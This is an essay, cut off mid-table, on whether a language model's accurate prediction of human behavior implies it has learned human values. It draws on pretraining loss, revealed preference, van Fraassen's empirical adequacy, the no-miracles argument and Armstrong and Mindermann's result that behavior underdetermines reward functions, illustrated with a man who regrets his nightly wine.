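# Does accurate prediction of human behavior imply that a model has learned human values?

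## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. One difficulty has always been that nobody knows how to write human values down in a form a machine could follow. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to offer a way around this. They learn from enormous amounts of human-written text, and they now predict much of what people say and even what they choose in psychology experiments. These words and choices presumably reflect people's values to some degree, so a model that predicts people well enough may have learned those values without anyone having to write them down.

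Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the training works and, still more, on what "human values" means.

### Predictive pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. At the start of predictive pretraining the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, are random, and its predictions are worthless. Developers then run the model over a very large body of text. At each position they measure how badly it predicted the token that really came next, and they adjust the weights slightly so that this token becomes more probable. The measure of error, which goes by the name of the loss, is the average negative log probability of the true tokens:

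L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum running from t = 1 to T

T is the number of tokens and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token at position t after seeing the ones before it. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the first word as given and invent some probabilities for the other three:

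- Model A gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so its loss is (2.303 + 0.693 + 1.609) / 3 = 1.535.
- Model B gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so its loss is (2.303 + 0.693 + 0.916) / 3 = 1.304.

Model B is the better predictor because it put more probability on "chocolate". The loss does not depend on whether the writer likes chocolate. It would be the same if the sentence came from an advertisement or from a polite guest who hates chocolate.

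Models are improving quickly by this measure. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. However, the loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which is a poor guide to how well the models predict people.

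Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training uses examples, feedback or reward to turn the base model into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of the model's answers and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it; here the actions are answers. Further training then pushes the model toward answers that score high.

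Post-training changes the aim from predicting what people write to producing what raters approve of, and the model loses some predictive accuracy as a result. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of hundreds of behavioral experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, to compute the negative log probability that each model gave to what the participants actually did. Base models predicted these responses better than their own post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations of the Qwen models. The base models themselves kept improving. So the claim that language models predict human behavior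 is mainly about base models, which few members of the public use.

### The inference in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning from prediction to values runs as follows.

1. The model predicts human behavior accurately.
2. Whatever predicts human behavior accurately has captured the causes of that behavior.
3. Human values are among those causes.
4. So the model has captured human values.
5. And so people can take those values out of the model and use them, for instance as the goal of another AI system.

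Few people would defend the argument in so bare a form, but there is something to be said for each step.

The first is a matter of degree. The best model that Binz and colleagues tested had an average loss of 1.557 on human responses, which corresponds to giving a probability of roughly 21 percent to what the participant did. This is far from certainty, and how impressive it is depends on how many responses each experiment allowed. When they also gave the models the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, the predictions barely improved or worsened. The evidence for step 1 is better for people in aggregate than for any individual.

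Step 2 draws on the idea, common among people who build these models, that prediction is a form of compression. A good predictor of a text can store it in few bits, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, shows that the pretraining loss, with the logarithm taken to base 2, is exactly the average number of bits needed per token. Compressing data well requires exploiting its regularities, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team behind that model treated good prediction of unseen data as a sign that the model had discovered structure in the world. But step 2 requires the model to have learned the structure that produced the data, and the structure it uses to compress the data may be different.

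Step 3 seems like common sense, since people act partly because of what they care about. But step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3 only if "human values" means the same thing in the premises and the conclusion. The phrase has several meanings, and what a person values in one sense can differ from what they value in another, even in ordinary life.

### Five senses of "human values"

Suppose a man orders wine every evening and says every week that he wishes he drank less. When a friend complains about a colleague with the same habit, he sees nothing wrong with the colleague's drinking. A model with access to his receipts and conversations could easily predict all of this. What it would then know about his values depends on what "values" means.

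| Sense | What settles it | The man and his wine |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | What he picks from what is on offer | He values wine in the evening as steadily as coffee in the morning |
| Stated values | What he says he cares about | He values drinking less |
| Judgments of cases | His verdicts on particular situations, his own or other people's | A nightly drink is nobody's business but the drinker's |
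| Considered values | What he would endorse caring about after reflection | Open until he reflects: perhaps his health, perhaps the hour in the bar with his friends |
| Idealized extrapolation | What he would want if he knew more, reasoned better and had become the person he hopes to be | Possibly something he has never bought or mentioned |

The first sense has the longest technical history. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of consumer behavior on observable choices alone, an approach that became known as revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces its passage into machine learning, where the usual version allows for some noise. It makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, meaning how much the person can expect to get out of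 it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. If someone drinks wine every night at seven but skips it once, such a model can treat the skipped night as a mistake. It can't treat the nightly drinking as the mistake, because it assumes that errors are random and so wouldn't repeat every night.

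There is a case for starting from choices. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, grants that an AI system can observe them and that they could help it respond sensibly in real time. An economist might add that the man could order water on any evening, whereas he gives up nothing by expressing his weekly wish. But Gabriel also points out that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving too little weight to the future, and that people who have had few opportunities learn to want less than they might. Choices also provide little data on rare situations such as emergencies, and many different reward functions fit the same choices. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships, which could reflect either ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried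 to repair the method by leaving out choices made under conditions like addiction, or by correcting preferences for known biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair depends on a judgment about which choices count, and that this judgment comes from outside the data. This seems right, because nothing on the man's receipts shows that the wine is the purchase to leave out.

Statements can be distorted in other ways. Edelman and colleagues observe that when researchers or institutions ask people to write down their values, some answer with slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or may only signal which side the writer is on. The man likewise may mean his remark, or he may say it on Mondays out of habit.

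Judgments of cases matter for language models because they are roughly what raters supply in post-training when they mark one answer as better than another. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained counterparts predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation, and repeated cooperation and coordination. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games, the post-trained models came out ahead in the comparisons by about four to one, and they also predicted simple choices between lotteries better. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts a model toward "behavior that people endorse rather than behavior they exhibit". Over several rounds people bluff and retaliate, and what they do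 diverges from what they endorse. The human players faced language models as opponents, mostly without knowing it, so the result may not carry over in full to games among people. It does show that a model can move closer to "values" in the sense of what people endorse while moving away from "values" in the sense of what their conduct shows.

Considered values, the fourth sense, are what most people have in mind when they hope that an AI system will respect human values. Two classic papers explain why neither choices nor statements can simply be substituted for them. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected that economists expect a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Sen's remedy, as *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts it, was to add a second layer, in which people rank whole preference rankings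 against each other. Someone can prefer wine to water and still rank the opposite preference as the better one to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had made a similar argument in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which holds that people have desires about their desires, and in particular want certain desires to be the ones that move them to act. In the wine example, the person seems to want his desire for wine not to be the one he acts on.

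The man's weekly regret about drinking wine is not enough to show what he values, because a wish about one's own desires can be as shallow as any other wish. On reflection, he might conclude that he had picked up the regret from his doctor, and that the evenings in the bar are among the best things in his life. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. If the man gives up wine next year, his receipts will be the same whichever kind of change caused it.

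The fifth sense goes beyond any reflection the man could actually carry out. Its best-known version in AI alignment is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI system would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster and better. We could learn the man's considered values by giving him time and asking him again, but nobody can ask his idealized self. Gabriel notes that a related approach, following the preferences a person would have if informed and rational, requires a corrective filter over observed preferences and is then no longer strictly empirical.

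Once these senses of "values" are separated, step 3 of the inference is much less obvious. Choices are the behavior to be explained, so they cannot be its causes, though the appetites behind them can. Considered values cause some of what people do, but people also do a good deal that those values do not cause and that they later regret. An idealized extrapolation of someone's values causes nothing at present, because the reflection that would produce it has not happened. At most, the dispositions that would lead to it already affect behavior. The more a sense of "values" resembles something one would want an AI system to act on, the less influence those values have on the behavior that the model learned to predict.

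### What alignment researchers mean

Technical researchers seldom specify which sense of "values" they mean. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers that cite at least one of four heavily cited papers on training models with human preferences or feedback. They sorted these by number of citations and kept 94 that dealt substantively with values. Two members of the team then reviewed each paper using a fixed list of questions. By their count, 79 percent of the papers neither define nor describe values, although 90 percent treat values as measurable. Preferences stand in for values in 82 percent of the papers, and principles serve as the basis in only 9 percent. In 91 percent, the researchers do not identify whose values they mean.

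These figures are rough. The annotators agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defines values, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.22. The choice of starting papers also tilts the sample toward work on preferences, so the 82 percent may well be too high for the field as a whole. Still, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, describes the definitions in the literature as diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing, and both reviews are unlikely to have misread the field in the same direction.

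Smart and colleagues trace this habit to revealed preference and to the assumption that an observer can infer a person's values from behavior. Anyone who defines values as preferences, and preferences as whatever best accounts for choices, needs little further argument to get from prediction to values. But step 4 then concerns values only in the first sense, and a system that acted on them would serve the man wine every evening and ignore the regret he expresses.

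### Containing, representing and being moved

"Captured", the verb in steps 2 and 4, is about as vague as the noun. The till in the man's bar records every glass he has bought. A patient person could work out his tastes from the information in that record, but nothing in the till uses that information. The bartender uses what she knows of his tastes to set out a wine glass before he arrives, and on the evening he asks for soda, her expectation is wrong. That expectation is a representation of what he wants, meaning an internal state that carries information about something, plays its part because it carries that information, and can be mistaken.

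The bartender can understand the customer's values without being motivated by them. She has heard him say every week that he would like to drink less. If she cares about that, she may offer him the soda before he asks. But if she earns a commission on wine, she may save the special offer for the evening when his resolve is weakest, which requires understanding his wish at least as well.

The same distinctions apply to a language model. Its training text includes many people who regret their drinking, so its weights very likely contain some information about what people would endorse on reflection. The model may or may not represent what people endorse separately from what they say and do. Step 5 depends on whether it does, because an engineer who wants to use the values has to be able to find them. A separate question is whether anything in the model favors those values, and much of the dispute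 over GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions ended up being about this. The pretraining loss has almost no bearing on this question because it measures only how well a model predicts text. Two models that make the same predictions get the same score, even if one would go on to help the man drink less and the other would sell him the bottle.

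## Empirical adequacy: what a good predictive record establishes

Physicists predict what a detector will register by positing electrons, which nobody has seen. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether this success is a reason to believe in electrons. Step 2 of the inference, that whatever predicts behavior accurately has captured its causes, assumes that it is. *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström, 2025) reports that both sides of the argument still have many supporters.

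### Accepting a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen gave the skeptical side its best-known modern form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He called a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. By "observable" he meant what people can perceive with their unaided senses. The moons of Jupiter qualify, because someone close enough would see them, but cells do not, because a person looking into a microscope sees only an image. A theory can be empirically adequate even if it is wrong about every unobservable thing it posits. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* points out that truth implies empirical adequacy, but not the reverse.

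In van Fraassen's more exact definition, a theory is a family of models (here, mathematical structures), and certain parts of each model represent what people can observe and measure. The theory is empirically adequate if the observable phenomena fit into those parts of at least one model. The other parts need not correspond to anything in the world.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits herself to working with it. She designs experiments around it, explains things in its terms and bets that new phenomena will fit it. Realists hold that acceptance also includes believing the theory to be true, whereas van Fraassen considers that further belief optional and thinks science can achieve its aim without it. On his reading, when Robert Millikan measured the charge of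 the electron, he filled in a number that atomic theory had left blank, and we need not add that he discovered something about an invisible object. A 2020 survey by Beebe and Dellsén suggests that many scientists see their own work in much this way.

With language models, behavior, including everything people write, is observable, and values are posited. Suppose the bar owner has a model that predicts both the man's orders and his weekly regrets. She can accept the model in van Fraassen's sense, using it to decide what stock to buy and expecting it to stay accurate, without believing that anything in it corresponds to what the man cares about. Whether anything does makes no difference for buying stock. It does matter for step 5, which proposes to take the values out of the model and have another system act on them, because that system would use only the posited values.

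The comparison with physics is imperfect. Atomic theory includes the claim that atoms exist, but a network is a long list of weights, and researchers have to work out what, if anything, its parts represent. This makes step 2 harder to defend, because it is unclear what the network's account of human values is. On the other hand, people have some access to their own values through reflection, which they don't have to electrons. A claim about the man's considered values is therefore easier to check than a claim about particles, at least if he is willing to think about it.

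### The no-miracles argument

The main argument for realism is that the success of science needs an explanation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make this success a miracle. The best theories make extremely accurate predictions, which would be an enormous coincidence if the theories were far from the truth. The better explanation is that they are at least approximately true.

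There is a plausible case for extending this argument to language models. A base model can continue a stranger's letter about a divorce or a debt in a way that sounds right to people who have been through one, and it would be strange if the model had got nothing right about what moves such people. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* uses AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to argue that if the standard argument is sound, then so is a version for AI systems. A follow-up by the same research group, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), weakens the claim to make it more plausible. Using the weather-forecasting system GraphCast as its example, it argues that predictive success supports only the existence of "quasi-representations", internal states that would count as representations if they were about something. This version is compatible with anti-realism and falls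 well short of step 4, because it requires only that something inside the network be organized in a helpful way, not that it be about what people value.

Van Fraassen denied that predictive success calls for this kind of explanation. Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones predict well, just as it is no surprise that surviving species of mice run away from cats. This selection explanation fits a trained network even better than a theory. Scientists usually propose a theory partly because they find it plausible, whereas training changes a network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error, and developers keep the versions that predict best.

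Jarrett Leplin objected that selection doesn't explain why a particular theory succeeds, just as the qualifying rounds at Wimbledon explain why the finalists as a group are so good but not what makes any particular finalist good. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends van Fraassen with a story about a psychic hotline. A customer picks a three-digit number at random, and a psychic named Clara names it correctly. He then learns that 100,000 people had guessed and that a computer had chosen Clara at random from those who guessed right. About a hundred people would have guessed right by luck, so he has little reason to think that Clara is psychic, even though he can't explain how she in particular got it right. The paper argues that if selection explains why we have successful theories, we don't owe a further explanation of why each one succeeds.

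But nobody would expect Clara to guess the next number, whereas a good language model goes on predicting text that played no part in its training. Leplin is therefore right that the model's continued success needs explaining. The coincidentalist paper allows for this by suggesting that testing may favor theories that are empirically adequate, which would explain why they keep succeeding. The same could be true of training. The network has found regularities in what people write that also hold in new text, and this explains its success without assuming that it has the values right.

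### Successful theories that were false

The history of science is also a problem for Putnam's argument. In 1981 Larry Laudan collected theories that had predicted well but turned out to be wrong about what exists. Ancient planetary astronomy is another famous case. Some of these theories even led to discoveries. John Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac used the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric to predict that all gases expand equally when heated. Joseph Priestley correctly predicted chemical properties of hydrogen from the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release.

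Realists have responded by believing only some of what a successful theory claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes several ways to do this, including believing only the parts needed for the theory's successful predictions. Alai's *Bayesian “No Miracle Argument” and the Priors of Truth* illustrates this one with a theory on which Zeus makes it rain whenever the barometer is low. The theory predicts rain successfully, but the prediction depends only on the true claim that it rains when the barometer is low, not on the claim that Zeus causes the rain.

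This refinement preserves realism about many old theories, but it weakens the inference from prediction to values. To predict that the man will say on Monday that he should drink less, a model needs to have learned that he says so on Mondays. It may not need to represent whether he means it. Even by the realist's standard, predictive success supports a claim about values only where the prediction could not have succeeded without that claim. There may be many such cases, particularly when people face choices they have never faced before, but someone has to identify them, because overall accuracy does not show which they are.

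Structural realists believe that successful theories get the relations among unobservable things right, but they leave open what those things are in themselves. Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, is stricter and trusts only what all the empirically adequate descriptions of the data have in common. In his view, astronomers have established a persistent discrepancy between visible matter and gravitational effects, but the data do not force them to explain it by a particular kind of particle. There is also a persistent discrepancy between what the man orders and what he says he wants, and any model that predicts him well has to reproduce it. He may want to drink less but lack the willpower, or he may be repeating something his doctor said. Both explanations could lead to the same predictions.

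Structural realism suits networks in one respect. A system can act on someone's values without knowing what values are, as long as it has the right relations, such as which outcomes he would endorse over others. But predictive success mainly supports relations that show up in behavior. The man chooses wine over water every evening, which may not be the ranking he would endorse.

### Why unlike cases count for more

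The argument from novel predictions is the strongest realist argument for thinking that a trained network has learned something true. Alai grants that a theory may fit known facts only because the people who built it were skilled and patient, and that it can get similar new facts right by extrapolation. He argues that a theory's truth is needed to explain its successful prediction of something improbable and unlike anything used to construct it. His main example is the discovery of Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict that there was another planet, and he gave its position to within one degree. Alai puts the probability of doing this by luck at about 1/180 · 1/180, or 0.00003.

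He uses the number to answer a well-known objection, that the no-miracles argument ignores base rates. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease but also comes out positive for one healthy person in ten. If only one person in a thousand has the disease, about 101 of every thousand people test positive, and only one of them is ill. Likewise, the success of a theory does not make it probably true if true theories are rare enough among the candidates. Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on this:

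P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)]

Alai assumes that 2% of the hypotheses scientists seriously test are true, and that a true hypothesis is certain to predict successfully. If a false hypothesis has a 0.003% chance of predicting successfully, one success raises the probability that a tested hypothesis is true from 2% to 99.85%. If only one hypothesis in 10,000 is true, one success still raises the probability to 77%, and a second of the same kind raises it to 99.999%.

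The calculation comes out very differently for a network that predicts familiar kinds of text. Training pushes every network toward accurate predictions, whether or not it has captured human values. If networks that have captured them predict well 95 percent of the time and other networks 90 percent of the time (both figures are invented), good predictions raise the probability that this network has captured human values from the same initial 2 percent to 2.1 percent. Good predictions would be much stronger evidence in situations where a network that hasn't captured human values would probably fail. Such a network is more likely to fail in situations unlike the training data, because extrapolation helps less there.

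Alai also maintains that a method can find hypotheses that predict radically new kinds of phenomena only if it finds true ones. Predictive pretraining is a test of this claim because it optimizes only for prediction. If base models successfully predict only behavior that resembles their training data, their success gives us little reason to believe that they have captured the causes of that behavior. If they also predict radically different behavior, Alai's argument supports the view that they have learned something true about people, though not necessarily about values.

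Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, objects to counting novelty in a theory's favor because the support for the theory would then depend on what scientists happened to know when they proposed it. General relativity implies that light bends near the sun, and the bending would support the theory just as well if Einstein had known about it beforehand. Syrjänen also thinks that when many scientists compete over a long time, some false theories will make successful novel predictions. He would instead judge a theory by whether its predictions are true, how specific they are, how much they cover, and their "counterfactual depth", which roughly concerns how they fare when circumstances differ.

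His objection is weaker against novelty in networks. We know how a network got its weights, and if an answer was in the training text, the network may just be repeating it. But it can be hard to tell what counts as new. Even if a psychologist designs an experiment that nobody has run, the training text probably contains reports of dozens of similar ones.

### How far real models are from empirical adequacy

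Language models are not empirically adequate, though the argument so far has granted that they are. Van Fraassen's definition covers all actual observable phenomena, past and future, including those that nobody will ever observe. An argument by Gideon Rosen, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how demanding this is. Our present evidence fits the hypothesis that a theory is adequate to everything observable, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that the theory is adequate to everything observed so far. Van Fraassen accepts that even belief in empirical adequacy is a risk, but he considers it a smaller one than belief in truth. A good result on a test sample supports a weaker claim than either hypothesis, since the sample is a small part even of what people have already observed.

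Even in physics, no current theory fits all observable phenomena exactly and everywhere, as Gyenis (2025) points out in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*. He argues that to apply empirical adequacy to real theories, we have to specify which aspects of the world a theory covers, how closely it must fit them, and in which regions of space and time. For a language model, we have to specify which behavior it predicts, how closely, and for which people and periods.

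It is hard to judge from a model's probabilities alone how close it comes to ideal prediction. A perfect model of a fair coin gives the actual outcome a probability of only one half, even though it has nothing left to learn. The 21 percent probability that Binz and colleagues' best model gave to people's responses could therefore partly reflect real randomness in people. But Binz and colleagues also found that adding facts about a participant made some predictions worse. An ideal predictor never does worse on average with more information, so the models clearly fell short here.

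It also matters how a test relates to the training data. Alai's barometer is a convenient illustration. Someone who has recorded its readings in one town for a year can test the rule that it rains when the barometer is low in three ways:

- She can check it against readings from the same year that she set aside. This is a test on held-out data, and the rule will do well.
- She can carry the barometer up a mountain. The reading falls because the air is thinner, even on a sunny day, and the rule fails under the changed conditions.
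- She can stay in town and push the needle down by hand. This is an intervention, and of course it does not bring rain.

Someone who knew about air pressure would have expected both failures, but the year of readings gave no warning of them.

The usual pretraining loss on new text is a held-out test that draws on much the same sources as the training data. Such a test can show that a model has not merely memorized its training text, but it gives less assurance that the model's predictions will hold for a different decade, culture, or even kind of situation. For example, base models led in the multi-round games of Shapira and colleagues, but not in single-round games.

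Predicting the effects of interventions is harder still. Suppose the man tends to have a second glass when a certain colleague is in the bar, but only because both of them go out on payday. A model that relies on the colleague's presence will predict the second glass well on held-out evenings, but it will fail when a friend brings the colleague along on a day that isn't payday. An AI system that acted on people's values would intervene constantly, by giving advice or changing the available options. It would need to know how people respond to such interventions, and a record of their behavior from before the system existed may not show this.

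### What a low average loss can hide

Even on held-out data, good average performance can conceal a large error about values. Suppose that one token in 10,000 reveals something about a person's values that the rest of the text does not, and that a model does badly on exactly these tokens, losing one extra nat on each. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one. Losing an extra nat means giving the true token only 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the probability it should have had, for instance 22 percent instead of 60. The effect on the average loss is

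ΔL = 1/10,000 × 1 nat = 0.0001 nats

If a model's loss is one nat higher on one token in 10,000, its average loss rises from 1.5 to 1.5001. If the loss on that token is five nats higher, enough to cut the true token's probability from 60 percent to 0.4 percent, the average still rises by only 0.0005.

By the same calculation, a model whose average loss is within 0.001 nats of the best that any predictor could achieve may still be losing ten nats on each value-revealing token. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 nats on each of those tokens would require an average within 0.00001 nats of the best possible, and nobody knows what the best possible loss on human writing is.

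The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption and may be too low. Values affect much of what people write besides explicit statements about what matters to them, including whom a narrator blames for a quarrel. If one token in a hundred reveals values, an extra nat of loss on each adds 0.01 to the average loss, which is easier to notice. Even at one in 10,000, a trillion training tokens would include 100 million that reveal values, so a large model may well learn to predict them.

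A language model's average loss does not show whether it has learned to predict the tokens that express people's values. To find out, a developer would have to decide which tokens those are and score them separately. If a man says "I should really drink less," whether his words belong among them depends on whether he means it.

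## Underdetermination: why behavior does not fix the values behind it

If someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we know she didn't buy six oranges, but we can't tell whether she bought, say, one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to introduce underdetermination, where the evidence fits several theories that disagree about what lies behind it. Looking in her bag would show what she bought. Values are harder to determine, because even if we knew what a person would do in every possible situation, we couldn't tell what he wants without assumptions about how he makes mistakes.

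### Theories that fit the same evidence

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. Physicists who thought light was a stream of particles had predicted that it travels faster in water than in air, and an experiment by Léon Foucault showed the opposite. Duhem thought the experiment showed only that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction was wrong, which did not refute the claim that light is made of particles. In the middle of the century the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief despite any evidence if they change enough of their other beliefs.

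Claims about values are in the same position. Suppose the bar owner believes that the man who orders wine every evening wants to drink less. That belief implies nothing about tonight's order unless she also assumes something about how his wants affect what he orders. If he orders wine, she can give up her belief about what he wants, or keep it and conclude that he has little willpower.

Rival theories may agree only on the evidence so far, or on all possible evidence. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but each new point rules out infinitely many of them, so more data helps. No amount of data would help in van Fraassen's example, because Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

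Laudan and Leplin doubted that permanent underdetermination is common. New instruments can distinguish theories that once looked equivalent, and a theory can also draw support from elsewhere, for instance by following from a broader theory with its own evidence. They concluded that anyone who claims a theory has an equivalent rival must show this case by case. Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to do so for human values.

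### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- The policy π gives what he does in every situation, including situations that never arise.
- The reward function R captures how much he wants each action, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all his skill, his biases and his weakness of will.

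A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behavior if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of acting on them would behave exactly as the person does. The task is to find the right pair, given π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI system already knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person would do and has nothing left to learn by watching him. They thus grant step 1 of the inference from prediction to values in the strongest possible form, far beyond what any language model achieves, and ask whether the values follow.

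Their Theorem 1 shows that behavior does not determine the reward function behind it. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. One could claim, for example, that the man in the bar cares only about orange juice, and that his planner turns every desire into an order for wine. This is absurd, but no observation of his behavior contradicts it. The theorem also has a second half, which is true by definition: if a planner can produce π, then some reward function makes it do so.

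The same point holds for probabilities. An observer who wants to know how strongly π supports R needs the likelihood

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), with the sum running over all planners

and P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation, cannot come from the behavior itself. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

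A larger archive would not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds in which the records of a person are identical but he prefers different actions. A procedure that relies only on the records chooses each action with the same probability in one world as in the other. The probabilities of the two actions add up to at most one, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are.

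### Milder ambiguities

Researchers had known since the beginnings of inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out a reward function from behavior, that the answer is not unique. The classic paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, assumes that the observed behavior is optimal and characterizes all the reward functions for which this is so. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition. In every situation s, and for every alternative action a,

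Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with the sums running over the situations s′ that may come next

V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from s′ onward if it keeps to its policy. Under the condition, the agent's action must lead, on average, to situations at least as good as those any other available action would lead to. A reward function that is zero everywhere always passes, because both sides are then zero. To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

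Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change which action is best. Other reward functions predict the same behavior in one environment but different behavior in another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits the observed behavior perfectly. If someone orders wine on 90 percent of evenings and water on the rest, rewards of ln 0.9 = −0.105 for wine and ln 0.1 = −2.303 for water reproduce the 90 percent exactly under the usual model of noisy choice. But these rewards may predict the wrong behavior once the environment changes, because they reflect only how often the person chose each drink in the old one.

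More data can reduce this ambiguity if the observer knows how the person chooses. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that if the noise in an agent's choices is of a known kind, observing the agent in suitably different environments, or when it has different degrees of patience, determines its reward up to a constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a comparable result for reward models trained on human feedback. If such a model estimates both the average reward of an answer and how much that reward varies, comparisons between answers are not enough to determine the two quantities, but adding data on how likely each answer is to meet two absolute standards is enough.

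All these results depend on fixing the planner in advance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) weakens this assumption, requiring only that the agent is learning to act well, so that its average shortfall disappears over time. In general, an observer can then find out the agent's favorite action in each situation but not how it ranks the others. To recover the whole reward function, she has to assume more, such as the noisy-choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the planner entirely open. Observing the person in more environments then no longer solves the problem, because some planner can always account for the new behavior while the reward function stays the same.

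### What the wrong reward function costs

Suppose the man always chooses coffee over tea in the morning and wine over water in the evening. Suppose also that he has thought hard about his drinking and that the regret he voices every week is sincere. His true reward function R is then +1 for coffee and water and −1 for tea and wine. His planner maximizes R in the morning and minimizes it in the evening.

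Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that fit any policy and call them degenerate. Their construction uses a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

- The indifferent planner always returns π, and the reward function is zero everywhere. On this account the man wants nothing and acts from pure habit.
- The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function is R_π. The man wants exactly what he does.
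- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is −R_π. The man always does what he least wants.

Another compatible pair reverses the signs of the true one. Its reward function is −R, and its planner, −p, flips the sign of any reward function it receives and then acts as p would on the result. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same. In this example, the reversed pair describes a believable man, who likes wine and drinks it gladly, but who would rather have tea in the morning and can't resist coffee.

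An AI system that brings the man his drinks doesn't have his weaknesses, so it maximizes whichever reward function it has inferred. The best possible day is worth 2 by his true values, and regret is how much less the day he gets is worth.

| Inferred reward function | Account of the man | Drinks the AI system serves | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
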